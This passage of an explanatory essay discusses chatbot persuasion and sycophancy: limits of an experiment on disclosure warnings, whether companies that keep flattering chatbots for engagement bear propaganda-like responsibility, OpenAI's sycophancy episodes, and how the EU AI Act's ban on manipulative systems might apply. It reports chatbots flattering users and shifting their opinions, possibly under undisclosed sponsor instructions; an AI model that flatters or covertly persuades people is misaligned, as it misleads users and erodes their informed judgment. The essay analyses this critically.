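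The policy experiment also had limits. The researchers chose 60 issues on which earlier chatbots had been fairly persuasive. People may start to ignore a warning they see every day. A sponsor could lie about its instructions, so the researchers argue that disclosures should be binding and open to auditing.

Smaller changes of opinion aren't necessarily better. The experiment measured support for policies and included no claims that could be scored as true or false. A warning might help people discount selective evidence, or it might make them dismiss good evidence along with bad. The same warning could make a health agency's accurate chatbot less persuasive.

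### Responsibility without a chosen message

A company may know that its chatbot flatters users and keep it that way because people like it. Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports Osler's argument that AI companies profit from engagement and would lose money by making their chatbots less sycophantic. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, some users objected, and the company said it would make the model "warmer and friendlier". Osler also doubts that companies will discourage people from discussing their personal lives with chatbots, because those conversations build trust and lead to more use.

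One view is that such a company is responsible in much the same way as a propagandist, because it makes a deliberate choice, benefits from it, and doesn't tell users how it affects their answers. On this view, the company can be responsible even if it doesn't care what people believe, just as a car company that knowingly keeps selling faulty brakes is responsible for the crashes even though it doesn't want anyone to crash.

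Others reply that "propaganda" is the wrong word when nobody has chosen a message. Alex Carey, who studied corporate propaganda, defined it as communication designed to instil beliefs its sponsors had chosen in advance. The maker of a sycophantic chatbot has chosen no such beliefs, and earns as much from a user who becomes surer that sweeteners are dangerous as from one who becomes surer that they are safe. Investigators who called this propaganda would look for a hidden political aim when they should be examining training data and user ratings.

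The objection to the word is convincing, but it doesn't excuse the company. Responsibility depends more on what the company knew, what it could have changed and how much harm it could have foreseen. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. A company that releases a similar model today can't claim the risk is unknown. The commercial motive is also less certain than Osler suggests, since people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less.

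Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, so regulators don't always have to prove that a company wanted that result. Intent still matters, because the ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A company could argue that it trained its chatbot to be pleasant and that sycophancy was a side effect, though this would be harder to defend if its own tests had shown the problem.

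For the ban to apply, the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that talked someone out of cancer treatment might meet those conditions, but one that left a user too sure of a claim about artificial sweeteners probably would not.
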